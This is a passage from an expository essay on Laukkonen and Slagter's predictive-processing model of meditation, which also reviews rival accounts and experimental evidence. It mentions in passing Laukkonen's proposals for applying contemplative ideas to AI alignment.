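# Ruben Laukkonen's predictive-processing account of meditation and its use in his AI proposals

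## The predicting brain and three kinds of meditation

Predictive processing is the theory in cognitive science that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses its errors to correct itself. In *From many to (n)one* (2021), Ruben Laukkonen and Heleen Slagter used it to explain what certain kinds of meditation do to the mind. They assume that the brain predicts from past experience, both the individual's and the species', and that the meditation they have in mind brings a person closer to the here and now by disengaging the processes that anticipate. They therefore propose that practice gradually reduces thinking about what is far off or not happening at all, until concepts fall away and only what they call pure awareness remains. They also place three well-known styles of meditation on a single continuum. The article is a theoretical review, and they end its abstract by calling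 for more rigorous experiments.

Laukkonen later applied this idea to AI. *Contemplative Wisdom for Superalignment* (Laukkonen, Inglis and colleagues, 2025) restates the 2021 model and argues that AI systems should likewise monitor themselves and hold their beliefs and goals lightly. The argument uses terms from the predictive-processing theory of the brain (priors, precision, hierarchy) and is hard to judge without knowing that theory.

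Laukkonen was a postdoctoral researcher in Amsterdam around the time of the 2021 article. He now directs the Flourishing Intelligence Program at Linacre College, Oxford, and is a senior researcher in the university's psychiatry department. According to the University of Oxford's page *Ruben Laukkonen*, he also has a personal background in Zen, Theravada Buddhism and Advaita, a non-dual school of Hinduism. He continues to work on AI, and his co-authors on *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) include staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Slagter did early laboratory research on meditation and attention at the University of Wisconsin, and received a European Research Council grant that supported the 2021 article.

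### Prediction, error, correction

The theory starts from the problem that the brain has no direct contact with the world. It has to work out what is going on from noisy signals from the eyes, the ears and the inside of the body. Laukkonen explains in the interview *Consciousness Catching Its Own Tail* that the brain makes this manageable by predicting the signals and then dealing only with the errors in its predictions.

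The brain holds a generative model, an internal model of what causes its sensory input. It uses this model to predict what input will arrive next, then compares the prediction with what does arrive. The difference is the prediction error. The brain then revises the model to make the next error smaller. The belief it held before the evidence arrived is the prior, and the revised belief is the posterior. Laukkonen adds that the errors only need to be small enough for the organism to act sensibly and stay alive, so the process does not guarantee an accurate picture of reality.

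Predictive accounts of meditation have to explain what meditators say they experience, so they depend heavily on a link between inference and consciousness. Prest and Berryman (2026), in *Towards an active inference account of deep meditative deconstruction*, associate what a person consciously experiences with the posterior, the brain's best current guess, and treat the inference behind it as unconscious. This link is the less secure part of the theory. Laukkonen himself cites the neuroscientist Anil Seth's remark that active inference is a theory "for" consciousness rather than a theory "of" it, meaning that it helps researchers describe the contents of experience but does not yet explain why there is any experience at all.

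The generative model has layers, which together form the predictive hierarchy. For example, when a woman is waiting for a bus to work, the lowest layer of her model predicts that a patch of red will get larger over the next fraction of a second. The layer above holds the belief that the red thing is a bus, and the next holds the belief that it is the number 12, which stops near her office. Her expectation of being at her desk by nine is higher still, and beliefs near the top, such as "I am a reliable person", may last for decades. Higher layers predict the activity of lower ones, and lower layers supply evidence for or against the higher ones. If the red thing turns out to be a fire engine, she corrects one low-level belief and keeps waiting. If no bus comes for half an hour, the errors reach higher layers and she stops expecting to be at her desk by nine.

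The temporal depth of a prediction or plan is how far it reaches beyond the present. The growing red patch has almost none, while the plan for the morning has a few hours. Higher layers of the hierarchy generally have more temporal depth because they track patterns that take longer to unfold. Abstraction and temporal depth are still different, since "that is a bus" is more abstract than "that is red" but both are about the present.

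While she waits, the woman pictures missing her meeting, then her manager's face, then the taxi she could have taken. This is counterfactual cognition, the representation of what is not the case, whether an imagined future or an alternative to the present. In Musing Mind's podcast episode *Meditation & Predictive Processing*, Laukkonen compares it to a tree, with few branches for the next second and a great many for next month. He thinks people owe their fiction and much of their art to this ability, so he doesn't consider it a defect. But he suspects that maintaining the whole tree through most of the waking day uses a lot of the brain's resources. He also thinks the tree is rooted in the sense of self. To predict even a small action, the brain must model the body that will perform it a moment later, so on his account the sense of self is itself one of the brain's predictions.

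### Precision, with a worked example

How far an error should shift a belief depends on precision, the confidence given to a belief or signal. Mathematically, precision is the inverse of the variance, so the more widely a quantity might be scattered around its estimate, the lower the precision. On the podcast, Laukkonen explains the term as "importance", which is convenient but inexact, since a person can be very sure of something trivial.

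Suppose the woman expects the bus in 10 minutes, because it usually takes that long, and a stranger at the stop tells her 20. If her uncertainty about each figure follows a bell curve, the best combined estimate is an average weighted by precision:

new estimate = (prior precision × prior + signal precision × signal) ÷ (prior precision + signal precision)

If her own expectation has a precision of 4 and the stranger's figure has a precision of 1, her new estimate is (4×10 + 1×20)/5 = 12 minutes. She has moved by only a fifth of the 10-minute error. If the precision of her prior is 1 instead of 4 and nothing else changes, her new estimate is (1×10 + 1×20)/2 = 15 minutes. The stranger's figure is no more believable than before, but it moves her further because she holds her old belief less firmly.

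She could also have reached 15 by keeping the precision of her prior at 4 and raising the precision of the stranger's figure to 4: (4×10 + 4×20)/8 = 15. Precisions add under this rule, so she ends with a precision of 8 in this third case, compared with 2 in the second. Trusting the old belief less and trusting the new signal more can therefore shift a belief equally far but leave very different amounts of confidence. The calculation doesn't show whether the shift was a good idea. If the bus comes after 11 minutes, the earlier estimate of 12 was closer than 15.

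### Acting to find out

So far the woman has only adjusted her beliefs to fit her evidence. Active inference extends predictive processing to action, since an agent can also change what evidence it receives. (Usage varies, and Laukkonen sometimes treats the two names as interchangeable.) In Prest and Berryman's version, the brain compares possible courses of action, or policies, by their epistemic and pragmatic value. Epistemic value is the information the agent expects to gain, and pragmatic value is the chance of getting an outcome it prefers. Walking to the corner to look up the road has epistemic value, while hailing a taxi has mainly pragmatic value. Expected free energy combines the two into a single quantity, and the agent favours the policy with the lowest expected free energy.

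The balance between the two values changes with precision. When an agent is unsure of its situation, pursuing what it wants right away is risky and it has more to learn, so looking around first becomes the better policy. Habits are learned beliefs about how to act. They influence the choice separately, without the agent weighing its options again, as when the woman walks to the same stop every morning though another is nearer.

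Some policies involve no movement. Turning her attention from an apology she is rehearsing to the sound of approaching engines is a mental action, and it changes which signals count for most in her next update. Laukkonen, Inglis and their co-authors describe meditation as training a system to adjust its own model through skilful mental actions.

### What meditators do

"Meditation" covers many activities. In *Attention regulation and monitoring in meditation* (2008), Lutz, Slagter and colleagues compared using the word without qualification to using "sport" as if all sports were the same. They gave researchers working descriptions of two styles, focused attention and open monitoring. The 2021 model adds a third, non-dual practice.

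In focused attention, the meditator tries to keep attention on one object, often the sensations of breathing around the nostrils. Attention soon wanders, for instance to a pain in the knee. The meditator is then meant to notice this, stop attending to the pain, and return to the breath. Lutz and his co-authors identify three skills in this: watching for distraction, disengaging from it, and redirecting attention. The first depends on meta-awareness, which is awareness of what one's own mind is doing. Beginners use all three skills constantly, but with long practice attention is supposed to stay on the breath almost without effort. A narrow focus may also make a person worse at noticing things outside it.

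Open monitoring usually starts with a period of focused attention to calm the mind. The meditator then gradually relaxes the focus on the breath while continuing to watch what happens in the mind and body. If a knee hurts, the meditator notices the ache, its unpleasantness, the urge to shift position and whatever follows, without returning to the breath or choosing any of these as a new focus. Novices often label what comes up. Vipassana, a Buddhist practice now taught widely in the West, is the best-known example of open monitoring. According to Lutz and his colleagues, the aim is to become aware of features of mental life that normally stay in the background, such as the emotional tone of a moment or a habitual interpretation of it. They are cautious about the benefits, writing that the practice "allegedly" makes people less reactive about their own life story.

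Both styles leave an observer in place, someone who attends to the breath or watches the pain come and go. Non-dual practice aims at awareness without a division between subject and object. It is awkward to teach because trying to stop doing anything is still doing something. In the Musing Mind interview, Laukkonen describes several ways around this problem. Zen has "just sitting", in which the meditator sits upright and alert with no task. Laukkonen guesses that the posture keeps people awake as their usual mental habits subside, when most people would otherwise fall asleep. Advaita teachers and some Zen teachers use self-inquiry, in which the meditator asks "Who am I?" and turns attention towards the apparent observer. A meditator with a sore knee would look for whoever seems to be feeling the pain. In the Tibetan traditions of Dzogchen and Mahamudra, a teacher tries to point the student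 directly to an awareness that is supposedly already there.

Laukkonen calls all three styles deconstructive, meaning that they take apart habitual ways of constructing experience, including the sense of self. He contrasts them with constructive practices, such as cultivating compassion or loving-kindness, which build new habits, and he thinks meditators need both. Other researchers use the word more narrowly. In *Reconstructing and deconstructing the self* (2015), Dahl, Lutz and Davidson sorted practices by their main psychological mechanism into attentional, constructive and deconstructive families. *Differential relationship between meditation methods and psychotic-like and mystical experiences* breaks down their scheme and lists focused attention and open monitoring in the attentional family. The deconstructive family covers practices that investigate experience in search of insight,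 including non-dual practices.

The mismatch can mislead someone who reads both literatures, because a result about "deconstructive meditation" in the 2015 sense may not apply to people who follow their breath. It also matters for the theory, because people practising focused attention are trying to hold the mind steady on one thing and need not intend to take anything apart. In Laukkonen and Slagter's model, the practice still dismantles part of the brain's predictive activity, but that claim needs its own evidence.

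## How meditation is said to switch off layers of prediction

Laukkonen and Slagter start from two assumptions they call "simple axioms", but the second is more open to question than the first. The first, that the brain predicts from past experience, is the basic premise of predictive processing. The second, that deconstructive meditation disengages anticipation, is a claim about what happens in meditators, and accepting it means accepting much of the conclusion. The rest of the model consists of an order in which predictions stop, a mechanism for losing them (shifts in precision), and a claim about what remains at the end. In the article's acknowledgements, Laukkonen and Slagter thank an anonymous colleague for ideas that the colleague thinks the article misrepresents.

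The argument depends on Laukkonen's claim, in the Musing Mind interview, that even the sensory present comes largely from the past. Light reaches the eye without any markings for distance, curvature or where one object ends, and the brain supplies these from what it has learned. Meditation teachers often tell beginners to return to the present by feeling their breath, but this also takes an observer and some steering of attention, and he counts both as constructions. A person who dropped everything that came from the past would therefore have to drop the observer along with the breath. In *Meditation Deconstructs the Predictive Mind*, the podcast's host, Oshan Jarow, quotes the article's version of this step, which is that someone who built no models with any duration would logically have something like a non-dual experience. This reasoning does not establish that anyone can stop predicting.

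The title *From many to (n)one* can be read as a summary of how meditation is said to progress. In ordinary waking life, many predictions compete for attention. Focused attention limits experience, as far as possible, to one of them, such as the feel of the breath, and non-dual practice is meant to leave none. Open monitoring fits this sequence less well, because the meditator lets many things back in without preferring any of them.

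### Three practices and a sore knee

Suppose a man sits down to meditate and after ten minutes his knee begins to ache. At first he mostly thinks about the ache. His knee also hurt last week, the cartilage may be wearing out, and he will have to cancel a walking holiday in June. In the model's terms, these thoughts are high-precision predictions from high in the hierarchy, with a temporal depth of months.

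In focused attention, the man returns to his breath each time knee pain or thoughts of the holiday distract him. According to the 2021 model, this raises the precision of breath sensations and lowers the relative precision of everything else. Predictions with the most temporal depth fall away first, so thoughts of the holiday fade before the ache does. Laukkonen describes this as a move from the narrative self to the experiencing self. The narrative self is a person's autobiography, running from early childhood into an imagined future. In this man's autobiography, he is a keen walker whose body is letting him down. The experiencing self is only the sense of being a body that is here and feels things. His knee still hurts, but he has moved from thinking to sensing, which is less abstract.

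Some invented numbers illustrate what "by comparison" means. If the thoughts have a weight of 5, the ache 3 and the breath 2, the thoughts have 50% of the total and the ache 30%. If he then concentrates and the breath's weight rises to 12, those shares fall to 25% and 15%, although the weights of the thoughts and the ache haven't changed.

Next he practises open monitoring. He lets go of the breath and attends to whatever comes up, including the ache, without preferring any of it. Nothing gains precision, and the breath loses its advantage. If he is now aware of twenty equally weighted things, each has 5% of the total. This is how equal precision can amount to low precision in relative terms, as Laukkonen and Slagter put it. But each share can shrink without the total falling, and the total must also fall if predictions are to fade and not just compete on equal terms. Jarow reads the model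 as saying that concentration drained precision from everything except the breath, so little is left anywhere when the meditator releases the breath.

Open monitoring mainly removes evaluations, such as the man's prediction that the ache is bad news and that he must move. He comes to treat his experience as an ongoing process rather than a true picture of reality, which researchers call dereification. *Learning to attenuate myself* (Becattini, Lifshitz and Miller, 2026) offers a way to apply this to pain by linking its intensity to the brain's confidence in error signals from the body, and its unpleasantness to an evaluation from a higher layer. Open monitoring would weaken the evaluation but not the signal, which fits reports that it makes pain less unpleasant without making it less intense. The man would still have a sense of being the one who notices the throbbing, the heat and the wish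 to straighten his leg, but he would mind them less.

In non-dual practice he tries to let go of that observer too. The model is less specific about precision here. Nothing gains it, but the prediction that someone here is looking at a knee over there should lose it, along with the sense of steering attention. Laukkonen takes imagined futures to be rooted in the sense of self, so they should not arise while the man keeps questioning who is looking. But in the Musing Mind interview Laukkonen describes no shift in weights that would complete the letting go, and says only that it has to happen by itself. The ache might then continue without seeming to belong to anyone. If the man let go completely, he should no longer perceive it as an ache in a knee, since a knee is also something his brain has learned to perceive.

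### Pure awareness and insight

Laukkonen and Slagter call the end point pure awareness, and they don't think meditation creates it. On the podcast, Laukkonen says that every level of the hierarchy is present at every moment, so a level that does not evaluate anything is always there underneath the one that does, though too briefly for people to notice. He thinks people often briefly experience it while surfing or playing music, or in the first moments after a nap. Meditators may be special in that they stay there knowingly. In 2025, Laukkonen and colleagues similarly wrote that the distinction between subject and object emerges from a more unified, "basal" awareness, which people overlook.

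The model also includes an account of insight. Most predictions go unnoticed, and a person takes their result for reality. During open monitoring, the meditator watches predictions arise without acting on them. The brain can learn from this because it can model its own models. Becattini and her co-authors would say that the experience goes from transparent to opaque, as a dream does when the dreamer realises it is a dream.

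Some of what a meditator learns this way is personal. The man may find that each stab of pain sets off the same story about getting old, and that the story upsets him more than the pain does. Laukkonen thinks the same watching can also lead to insights that Buddhists regard as fundamental: experiences do not last, clinging to them causes suffering, and no self can be found in them. He finds this unsurprising, because on the predictive account experiences are temporary constructions that arise automatically.

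The match is weaker evidence for the theory than it may seem. A meditator who watches his thoughts come and go observes only that, not precision or a hierarchy, and many other theories of the mind allow for it. If he has been to a few classes, he has probably also heard what he is supposed to find. It is also unclear how insight relates to the end point, a state without concepts. Laukkonen places insight in open monitoring, where someone is still present to have it. Without concepts, the meditator could hardly form the thought that nothing lasts, so he would have to draw that conclusion afterwards.

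Laukkonen does not want people to live without predictions. According to a passage from the article that Jarow reads out on Musing Mind, counterfactual thinking shrinks during meditation but may be richer and more flexible in daily life afterwards. High precision is part of what makes something a habit, so redistributing precision should loosen it. Laukkonen contrasts this with psychedelics, which he thinks relax high-level beliefs in a way that leads the brain to produce strange new predictions instead of going quiet. Loosening habits does not always help people, though. Jarow reports Laukkonen's warning that a mind that has lost its structure might simply rebuild itself as it was before, or worse.

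### Rival mechanisms

Prest and Berryman agree that meditation reduces temporal depth, but they think this is a by-product. Their account starts from mental tension, a feeling of tightening that they associate with what Buddhists call clinging. Someone looking at an object, for example, might notice a slight pressure behind the eyes and let it go. They propose that letting go of this tension lowers the precision of all the beliefs about the world and the body at one level of the hierarchy.

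The account uses active inference to explain what happens next. An agent that has become unsure of everything at some level would normally get up and look around. But moving is risky if every movement has unknown consequences, and a trained meditator has a habit of sitting still, so the remaining option is to gather information from the level below. In daily life this would settle the question, and the agent would return to the higher level, confident again. The meditator releases the tension at the lower level too, and so has to go down another level. Plans at lower levels cover shorter stretches of time, which is why temporal depth shrinks. The man with the sore knee might first lose confidence in "my knee is wearing out", then in "this is my knee", until he was left with heat and pressure that he no longer assigned to anything.

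Both accounts rely on changes in precision, but they can place those changes at different levels. In the 2021 model, focused attention gives the breath more precision, as when the woman at the bus stop trusts the stranger more. Prest and Berryman propose that the higher belief loses precision, as when she trusts her own expectation less, and that the senses gain precision only relative to it, if at all. They point out that Laukkonen and Slagter already explain open monitoring this way, and they extend the explanation to all meditative deconstruction. If they are right, a man deep in concentration need not be any surer of his breath than before, because he is less sure of everything else.

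Prest and Berryman's version explains more about why deep meditation should feel still and pleasant. In their account, meditators act on few of their high-level goals, and the brain saves the effort of planning far ahead. But wanting to meditate is a high-level goal too, so it is not obvious what keeps the process going once confidence at the top level is gone. They reply that high-level thinking returns now and then until late in the session, and that experts release tension out of habit, without needing a plan. This seems reasonable for experts, but Prest and Berryman don't explain how anyone acquires the skill. They list a computer simulation of the process as future work.

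The sense of self is a problem for any account that relies mainly on temporal depth, because it could fade in two ways. The brain could flatten its self-model by no longer predicting far ahead, or it could keep the model and give less precision to the evidence about itself. Brains briefly lower this precision all the time. To start moving an arm, for example, the brain has to turn down the signals that the arm is at rest. If the model of oneself as an agent belongs to the deepest layers, flattening it should dim consciousness in general, as deep sleep or anaesthesia does, and leave poor memories. Yet some people describe experiences without a self as vivid. Lower precision explains this more easily, though both changes could happen together. With lower precision, a meditator could also feel that nobody was meditating while their brain still used a self-model to direct attention.

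Becattini and colleagues explain one change in the self, the fading of the body's boundaries, in a way that almost reverses the 2021 model. Their explanation concerns the body-scan, in which a meditator moves attention through the body part by part. Beginners find blind spots, often in the legs or the middle of the torso, where they feel nothing. With practice they come to feel these areas too and can sweep their attention freely through the whole body, which is when the boundaries are supposed to dissolve. This is puzzling because attention usually makes a sensation stronger.

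They propose that the body fades because the practice makes the brain's low-level predictions about it very accurate. Accurate predictions leave little error, and the brain damps down signals that it fully expects, much as an unchanging shape at the edge of vision fades when a person stares at a fixed point. They class the later phase of the body-scan as open monitoring, in which, according to the 2021 model, high-level predictions become weaker, less frequent and shorter. The two mechanisms may therefore work together. They also concede that some meditators may feel their bodies dissolve because their tradition has led them to expect it. An unexpected tap on the shoulder might help to separate the explanations, because it should stand out sharply if the brain is predicting accurately and much less if it has stopped making predictions.

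### Do the practices form a single line?

Laukkonen says on Musing Mind that there are many techniques, each probably with slightly different effects on the brain, and that the model covers a rather narrow set. Even so, there is reason to doubt the order of the techniques, because techniques that differ in several ways need not fall into one order. *Neurodynamic profiles in the alpha band distinguish different forms of meditation* separates them by several features of attention, including its width, intensity, clarity and stability. Focused attention and the body-scan are both narrow and intense, but focused attention stays in one place while the body-scan moves. Open monitoring is broad and flexible. People doing a body-scan also often go back and forth between focusing and open monitoring within a single session.

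Deep concentration is a harder case for the model. Prest and Berryman describe the jhānas, a traditional series of absorptions that a meditator can enter by focusing on one object. In the later ones, the sense of having a body is supposed to disappear, then the sense of space, and eventually almost everything else. If these descriptions are accurate, a person can get from focusing on the breath to near the far end of the line without either of the other two practices.

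Cooper, Ventura and Northoff (2022), in *Beyond the veil of duality*, think that reaching non-dual awareness probably depends more on proficiency than on the type of meditation, since long-term meditators from different backgrounds report it. They argue that as people become more proficient, the brain network involved in thinking about oneself and the network involved in directing attention outwards stop working against each other. Teachers often start people with focusing on the breath, so a comparison between techniques can easily become a comparison between beginners and experts.

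The best reply is that the continuum measures how much prediction remains, whichever technique the person uses. The three styles would then mark the points people usually reach with them, and someone with a gift for concentration could reach the far end by focusing on the breath. This preserves the continuum, but it makes the ranking of the three styles a rough generalisation about meditators. It also brings the model close to that of Prest and Berryman, who chose to model the process rather than the technique because a technique does not reliably produce the experience it aims at, and because meditators often report that technique drops away in deeper states.

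### What remains when prediction stops

Laukkonen and Slagter write of "unveiling" pure awareness, which suggests that something was there all along behind the predictions. Predictive processing does not support the idea that this something is the world as it really is. On Laukkonen's account, nobody can see distance or separate objects without drawing on the past, so a person who lost those predictions would know less about their surroundings. Prest and Berryman quote the meditation teacher Rob Burbea, whose book Laukkonen recommends to podcast listeners. Burbea denies that things appear in their "bare actuality" as clinging fades, and writes that without clinging they do not appear at all. Prest and Berryman conclude that equanimity changes what people perceive but does not give them access to the way things are.

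A more modest claim is still defensible. Laukkonen and colleagues define emptiness as recognising that concepts, goals and beliefs are approximate, context-dependent representations of things that keep changing. A person can learn this by watching a model break down, even if they never perceive the world without a model. The man may discover that his own mind supplied the dread about his knee, but he won't learn from this whether the cartilage is torn. If it is, the dread was a fairly good prediction.

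The other possibility is that meditation reveals something about awareness itself. Josipovic (2025), in *Without birth, without death*, takes this view but thinks that researchers often misunderstand what they are looking for. Josipovic, a psychologist at New York University with more than forty years of contemplative practice, criticises a general way of thinking rather than the 2021 model, and cites Laukkonen and Slagter only on the timelessness of non-dual awareness. For Josipovic, non-dual awareness is present in every conscious experience, usually unrecognised, and knows itself without using any mental representation. A meditator may recognise it after progressing through attention, monitoring and meta-awareness, but the progression does not produce it.

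Laukkonen could accept that much, since he also says that the awareness is already there. He and Josipovic disagree about what else can be present at the same time. Josipovic holds that non-dual awareness can accompany full perception and ordinary thought, and that a silent mind may lack it. If so, the amount of prediction left in a person's mind is a poor guide to whether their experience is non-dual. The 2021 model would at best describe the special case in which non-dual awareness occurs without any other content. Josipovic reserves the term "pure awareness" for that case.

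Josipovic is more careful than many writers about drawing conclusions about reality. Everything may seem to consist of awareness to someone in this condition, but falling on the floor will still hurt. The positive part of the account is much harder to check. Josipovic maintains that non-dual awareness cannot doubt itself once it has recognised itself, and that participants who are unsure whether they have experienced it therefore have not yet experienced it. Researchers who sorted people by that rule would get a group in which everyone was certain, so they could not treat the certainty as evidence that the description is right.

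## What experiments show about the meditation model

The 2021 article is a theoretical review with no new experiments, so evidence for its model has to come from other work. If Laukkonen and Slagter are right, beliefs high in the hierarchy should have less influence on what people see during meditation, and the brain should respond differently to surprising input. Brain activity linked to the self should also weaken gradually from focused attention to open monitoring to non-dual practice.

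Many published findings fit these expectations, but few test them. A test needs a result that could have counted against the model and that rival accounts would not have predicted equally well. Some of the best-known studies also appeared years before the article, so Laukkonen and Slagter could draw on them when they built the model.

### A different picture for each eye

Binocular rivalry experiments come closest to testing the model directly. When an experimenter shows a house to one eye and a car to the other, people usually see the house for a few seconds, then the car, then the house again, with brief patchy mixtures in between. According to predictive accounts, this happens because the brain holds a firm high-level belief that two objects cannot occupy the same place, so it settles on one at a time. Someone who held that belief less firmly should see the mixtures for longer.

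Early evidence comes from *Meditation alters perceptual rivalry in Tibetan Buddhist monks* (2005), for which Carter, Presti and colleagues tested 76 monks in the Himalayas. They reported results from 23, who looked at horizontal lines with one eye and vertical lines with the other. Compassion meditation made no difference to how long the monks saw one set of lines before it switched to the other. After "one-point" meditation, a form of focused attention, half the monks reported that each set lasted much longer, and three said that what they saw stayed the same for five minutes while they meditated.

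Longer mixtures of the two pictures are a much smaller part of this result. According to Prest and Berryman, they occurred in one monk, and Laukkonen and Slagter took them as a sign of weakened high-level beliefs. That monk had been practising focused attention, which should seemingly hold one picture steady. Another monk saw the vertical lines as broad, bright columns with the horizontal lines faintly visible behind them. He saw both pictures at once but at different depths, so his brain may still have been applying the rule that two things can't be in the same place.

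Katyal, Abdoun and colleagues (2024), in *Reduced processing of afforded actions while observing mental content*, also analysed mixtures, using results from 14 meditators with at least 10,000 hours of practice and 20 novices with two days of training. After open monitoring, mixtures lasted 28% longer in the novices, but the duration of single pictures did not change. In the experts, nearly everything lasted about 13% longer. If long practice weakens the belief that objects can't overlap, the experts should have shown the effect more specific to mixtures. The instructions also asked people in the meditation condition to continue "trying to keep the images fused", so the novices may simply have followed this instruction.

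That experiment mainly tested dereification, and here the experts did better. One eye saw plain lines and the other saw a pair of objects, such as a teapot and a cup. Sometimes the teapot seemed to pour into the cup, and sometimes both were upside down and facing apart. Without meditation, the experts saw the objects for relatively longer when the objects suggested an action. This preference disappeared after open monitoring, as Katyal and colleagues had predicted, and the novices showed no such change. This result fits the idea that open monitoring removes the urge to act on what one sees. But a brain rhythm linked to movement changed in the opposite direction to the one they predicted, and meditation did not reduce the difference in how real the two kinds of picture felt.

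All these results depend on what meditators say they saw. Meditators know that researchers recruited them for their skill, which could influence what they report, and someone deep in concentration may misjudge how long a picture lasted. In *The Effect of Meditation Style on Binocular Rivalry*, a master's thesis that Slagter supervised, Röder (2024) tried to avoid relying on reports by using electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity at the scalp. If each picture flickers at a different rate, the visual system responds at both rates, and the stronger response should show which picture the person is seeing. Twelve experienced meditators reported fewer switches during both focused attention and open monitoring, but the EEG showed no such reduction. The two measures did not correlate, so the EEG method may not have worked.

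*Control over conscious perception through meditation* (Slagter, Selvam and colleagues, 2026), a later conference poster with Laukkonen among the authors, reports a study of 26 advanced meditators. The researchers predicted that focused attention would make single pictures last longer and open monitoring would make mixtures last longer. Participants again reported fewer switches in both conditions, and some reported that what they saw stayed the same for up to three minutes. The EEG method worked better this time. Its results closely matched participants' reports when they were not meditating, and the first analyses confirmed some of the very long durations. Röder is a co-author, so the two studies may not be fully independent.

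Fewer switches only weakly support the model, though, because both of its predictions lead to them. A woman who sees only the house for a minute reports no switches, and neither does one who sees only a patchwork. Most theories of attention would also predict that intense concentration holds a picture steady. The model's distinguishing prediction is longer mixtures in open monitoring, but the poster's abstract gives no result for those, so the full analysis could still contradict the model.

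### Odd sounds

Researchers can measure surprise by playing the same tone repeatedly, with an occasional different one. The brain responds more strongly to the odd tone within about a quarter of a second, even if the listener isn't paying attention. Predictive accounts treat this mismatch response as a prediction error, so it seems well suited to testing a theory in which meditation switches off predictions.

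It is hard to say whether the model predicts a larger or smaller brain response to an odd tone among repeated ones. Concentrating on the breath gives sounds less relative weight, which should make the response smaller. In open monitoring, the meditator stops favouring the breath, so the response might grow again. But if the meditator has also stopped expecting the usual tone, an odd one violates no expectation and the response should shrink. The model could be made to fit either result afterwards, so a useful experiment would need a predicted direction for each practice, stated in advance.

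So far there is no clear pattern in brain responses to surprising stimuli for the model to explain. In *Neurophysiological mechanisms of focused attention meditation*, Lieberman, McConnell and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 independent studies and found consistent trends in the strength of several brain rhythms and in the complexity of brain activity. Their abstract lists no trend in responses to surprising stimuli. The studies had between 1 and 68 participants, with an average of 28, and participants' meditation experience ranged from none to tens of thousands of hours.

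Under the model, focused attention should also have the weakest deconstructive effect. When Fucci, Abdoun and colleagues (2018) compared it with non-dual meditation in *Differential effects of non dual and focused attention meditations*, they noted that little was known about the basic processes behind deconstructive practices. The model's boldest claims, which concern these practices, therefore have the least evidence.

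### Losing the self by degrees

The evidence on the self comes mainly from magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces. For *Mindfulness-induced selflessness* (2013), Dor-Ziderman, Berkovich-Ohana and colleagues recorded 12 Vipassana meditators who averaged about 11,000 hours of practice. For 30 seconds at a time, they thought about what characterised them, then experienced what was happening to them in the present, then experienced the present without being at its centre. These three states correspond closely to the model's narrative self, its experiencing self and the absence of both.

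When the meditators dropped the narrative, fast "gamma" activity (60 to 80 cycles per second) decreased, mostly in frontal areas. When they also dropped the sense of being at the centre, slower "beta" activity (13 to 25 cycles per second) decreased in a network that included frontal and parietal areas. These results fit a hierarchy in which different layers fade in turn, but they fit equally well with two separate systems that have no common scale, because the second step did not continue the change seen in the first. The first step may also partly reflect mood, since ten of the 12 meditators had negative or mixed feelings while they thought about themselves, and only one did in each of the other two states.

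Dor-Ziderman and colleagues also asked the meditators to describe the selfless state. Four described experience without an owner. In these four, beta activity fell further in a region of the right parietal lobe than in six others who described the state differently. The result is appealing because it links a brain signal to a particular experience, but it rests on four people. These four were also the most experienced in the group, so the difference could come from their years of practice rather than from what they felt during those 30 seconds.

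In a follow-up, *Self-specific processing in the meditating brain*, Dor-Ziderman, Ataria and colleagues (2016) studied a 64-year-old man who had meditated for about 40 years. He could produce three states on request: one with a normal boundary between himself and the world, one in which it began to dissolve, and one in which it was gone. He is also a co-author, but took no part in the hypotheses or the analysis. The researchers linked these states to beta activity on the right side of the brain, in the temporo-parietal junction and the medial parietal cortex. They partly confirmed this in ten other meditators, using recordings from the 2013 study.

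The meditator's interviews may be more useful for assessing the model than his brain scans. As his self-boundary weakened, so did his sense of time, which eventually disappeared. Laukkonen and Slagter would expect this if the self and temporal depth depend on each other. Some bodily feeling remained even when the boundary was gone. The interviews suggest that the loss of self can come in degrees. But he went through all the stages without switching between the model's three practices, so the interviews provide little evidence about whether focused attention, open monitoring and non-dual practice correspond to those degrees.

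Inferring an experience from activity in a brain region is risky. The 2016 study treats the temporo-parietal junction as helping to unite self and body, whereas other researchers associate it with attention. Both can be right, since most regions have several functions. Less beta activity there doesn't show that the brain has given less precision to a belief about the self. To show that, researchers would need a task in which such a belief affects what people do, and a way to measure how much.

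### Fewer layers but more complex activity

Atad, Mediano and colleagues (2025) reviewed 17 studies in *Meditation and complexity* and found a trend: brain activity was generally more complex during meditation than during rest or mind-wandering, especially in people with more than five years' experience. If meditation switches off layers of prediction, we might expect brain activity to become simpler instead.

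Complexity here is a property of the recorded signal, not the number of layers in a generative model. One common measure, Lempel-Ziv complexity, counts the distinct patterns in a sequence. The sequence ABABABAB has low complexity because "AB four times" describes it completely, while ABDCBADC has no such shortcut. A signal can become more complex even when the number of layers falls. Atad and colleagues suggest that high-level networks in the brain may normally suppress information from the senses, so activity becomes more varied when these networks relax.

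This removes the contradiction, but it does not make the result evidence for the model. Atad and colleagues point out that predictive theories of meditation did not explicitly predict how complexity would change and could have accommodated a change in either direction. The theories are just as flexible about how much sensory information reaches higher brain regions. *Neural correlates of nonjudgmental perception induced through meditation* (Goldin and Katyal, 2021), which Prest and Berryman cite, also reported longer mixtures in rivalry and proposed that less of this information was reaching higher regions, whereas Atad and colleagues propose that more does. Those who argue that meditation weakens high-level beliefs can appeal to either explanation, so they need to say which one they expect.

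The comparison closest to the model's ordering of practices involved ten Theravada monks. In *Mindfulness meditation styles differently modulate source-level MEG microstate dynamics and complexity*, D'Andrea, Croce and colleagues (2024) recorded each monk's brain activity during six minutes of focused attention and six of open monitoring, with rest periods before and after. They reduced the recordings to sequences made up of nine recurring patterns. These sequences were least complex at rest, more complex in focused attention and most complex in open monitoring.

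The model ranks the first two practices in that order, but the simplest explanation is that open monitoring lets more things into the mind. D'Andrea and colleagues interpret it as the more diverse state, in which people process sensations, feelings and thoughts together. They also link it to greater use of attention and executive control, which fits poorly with the idea that it is a step towards doing nothing. The experiment did not include non-dual practice. If that practice leaves the mind almost without content, complexity might fall again at some point, and a study of all three practices could test this.

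These ten monks' result for open monitoring was also by far the largest effect in the 2025 review, and it raises the average for experienced meditators. Another study in the review recorded 22 people with an average of nearly 22,000 hours of practice and found lower complexity in meditation than in mind-wandering. Studies with an upper frequency limit of 45 cycles per second or lower found higher complexity on average, while those that kept frequencies up to 60 or more found slightly lower complexity. The general trend may well be real, but it isn't reliable enough to decide between theories.

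### When experience stops

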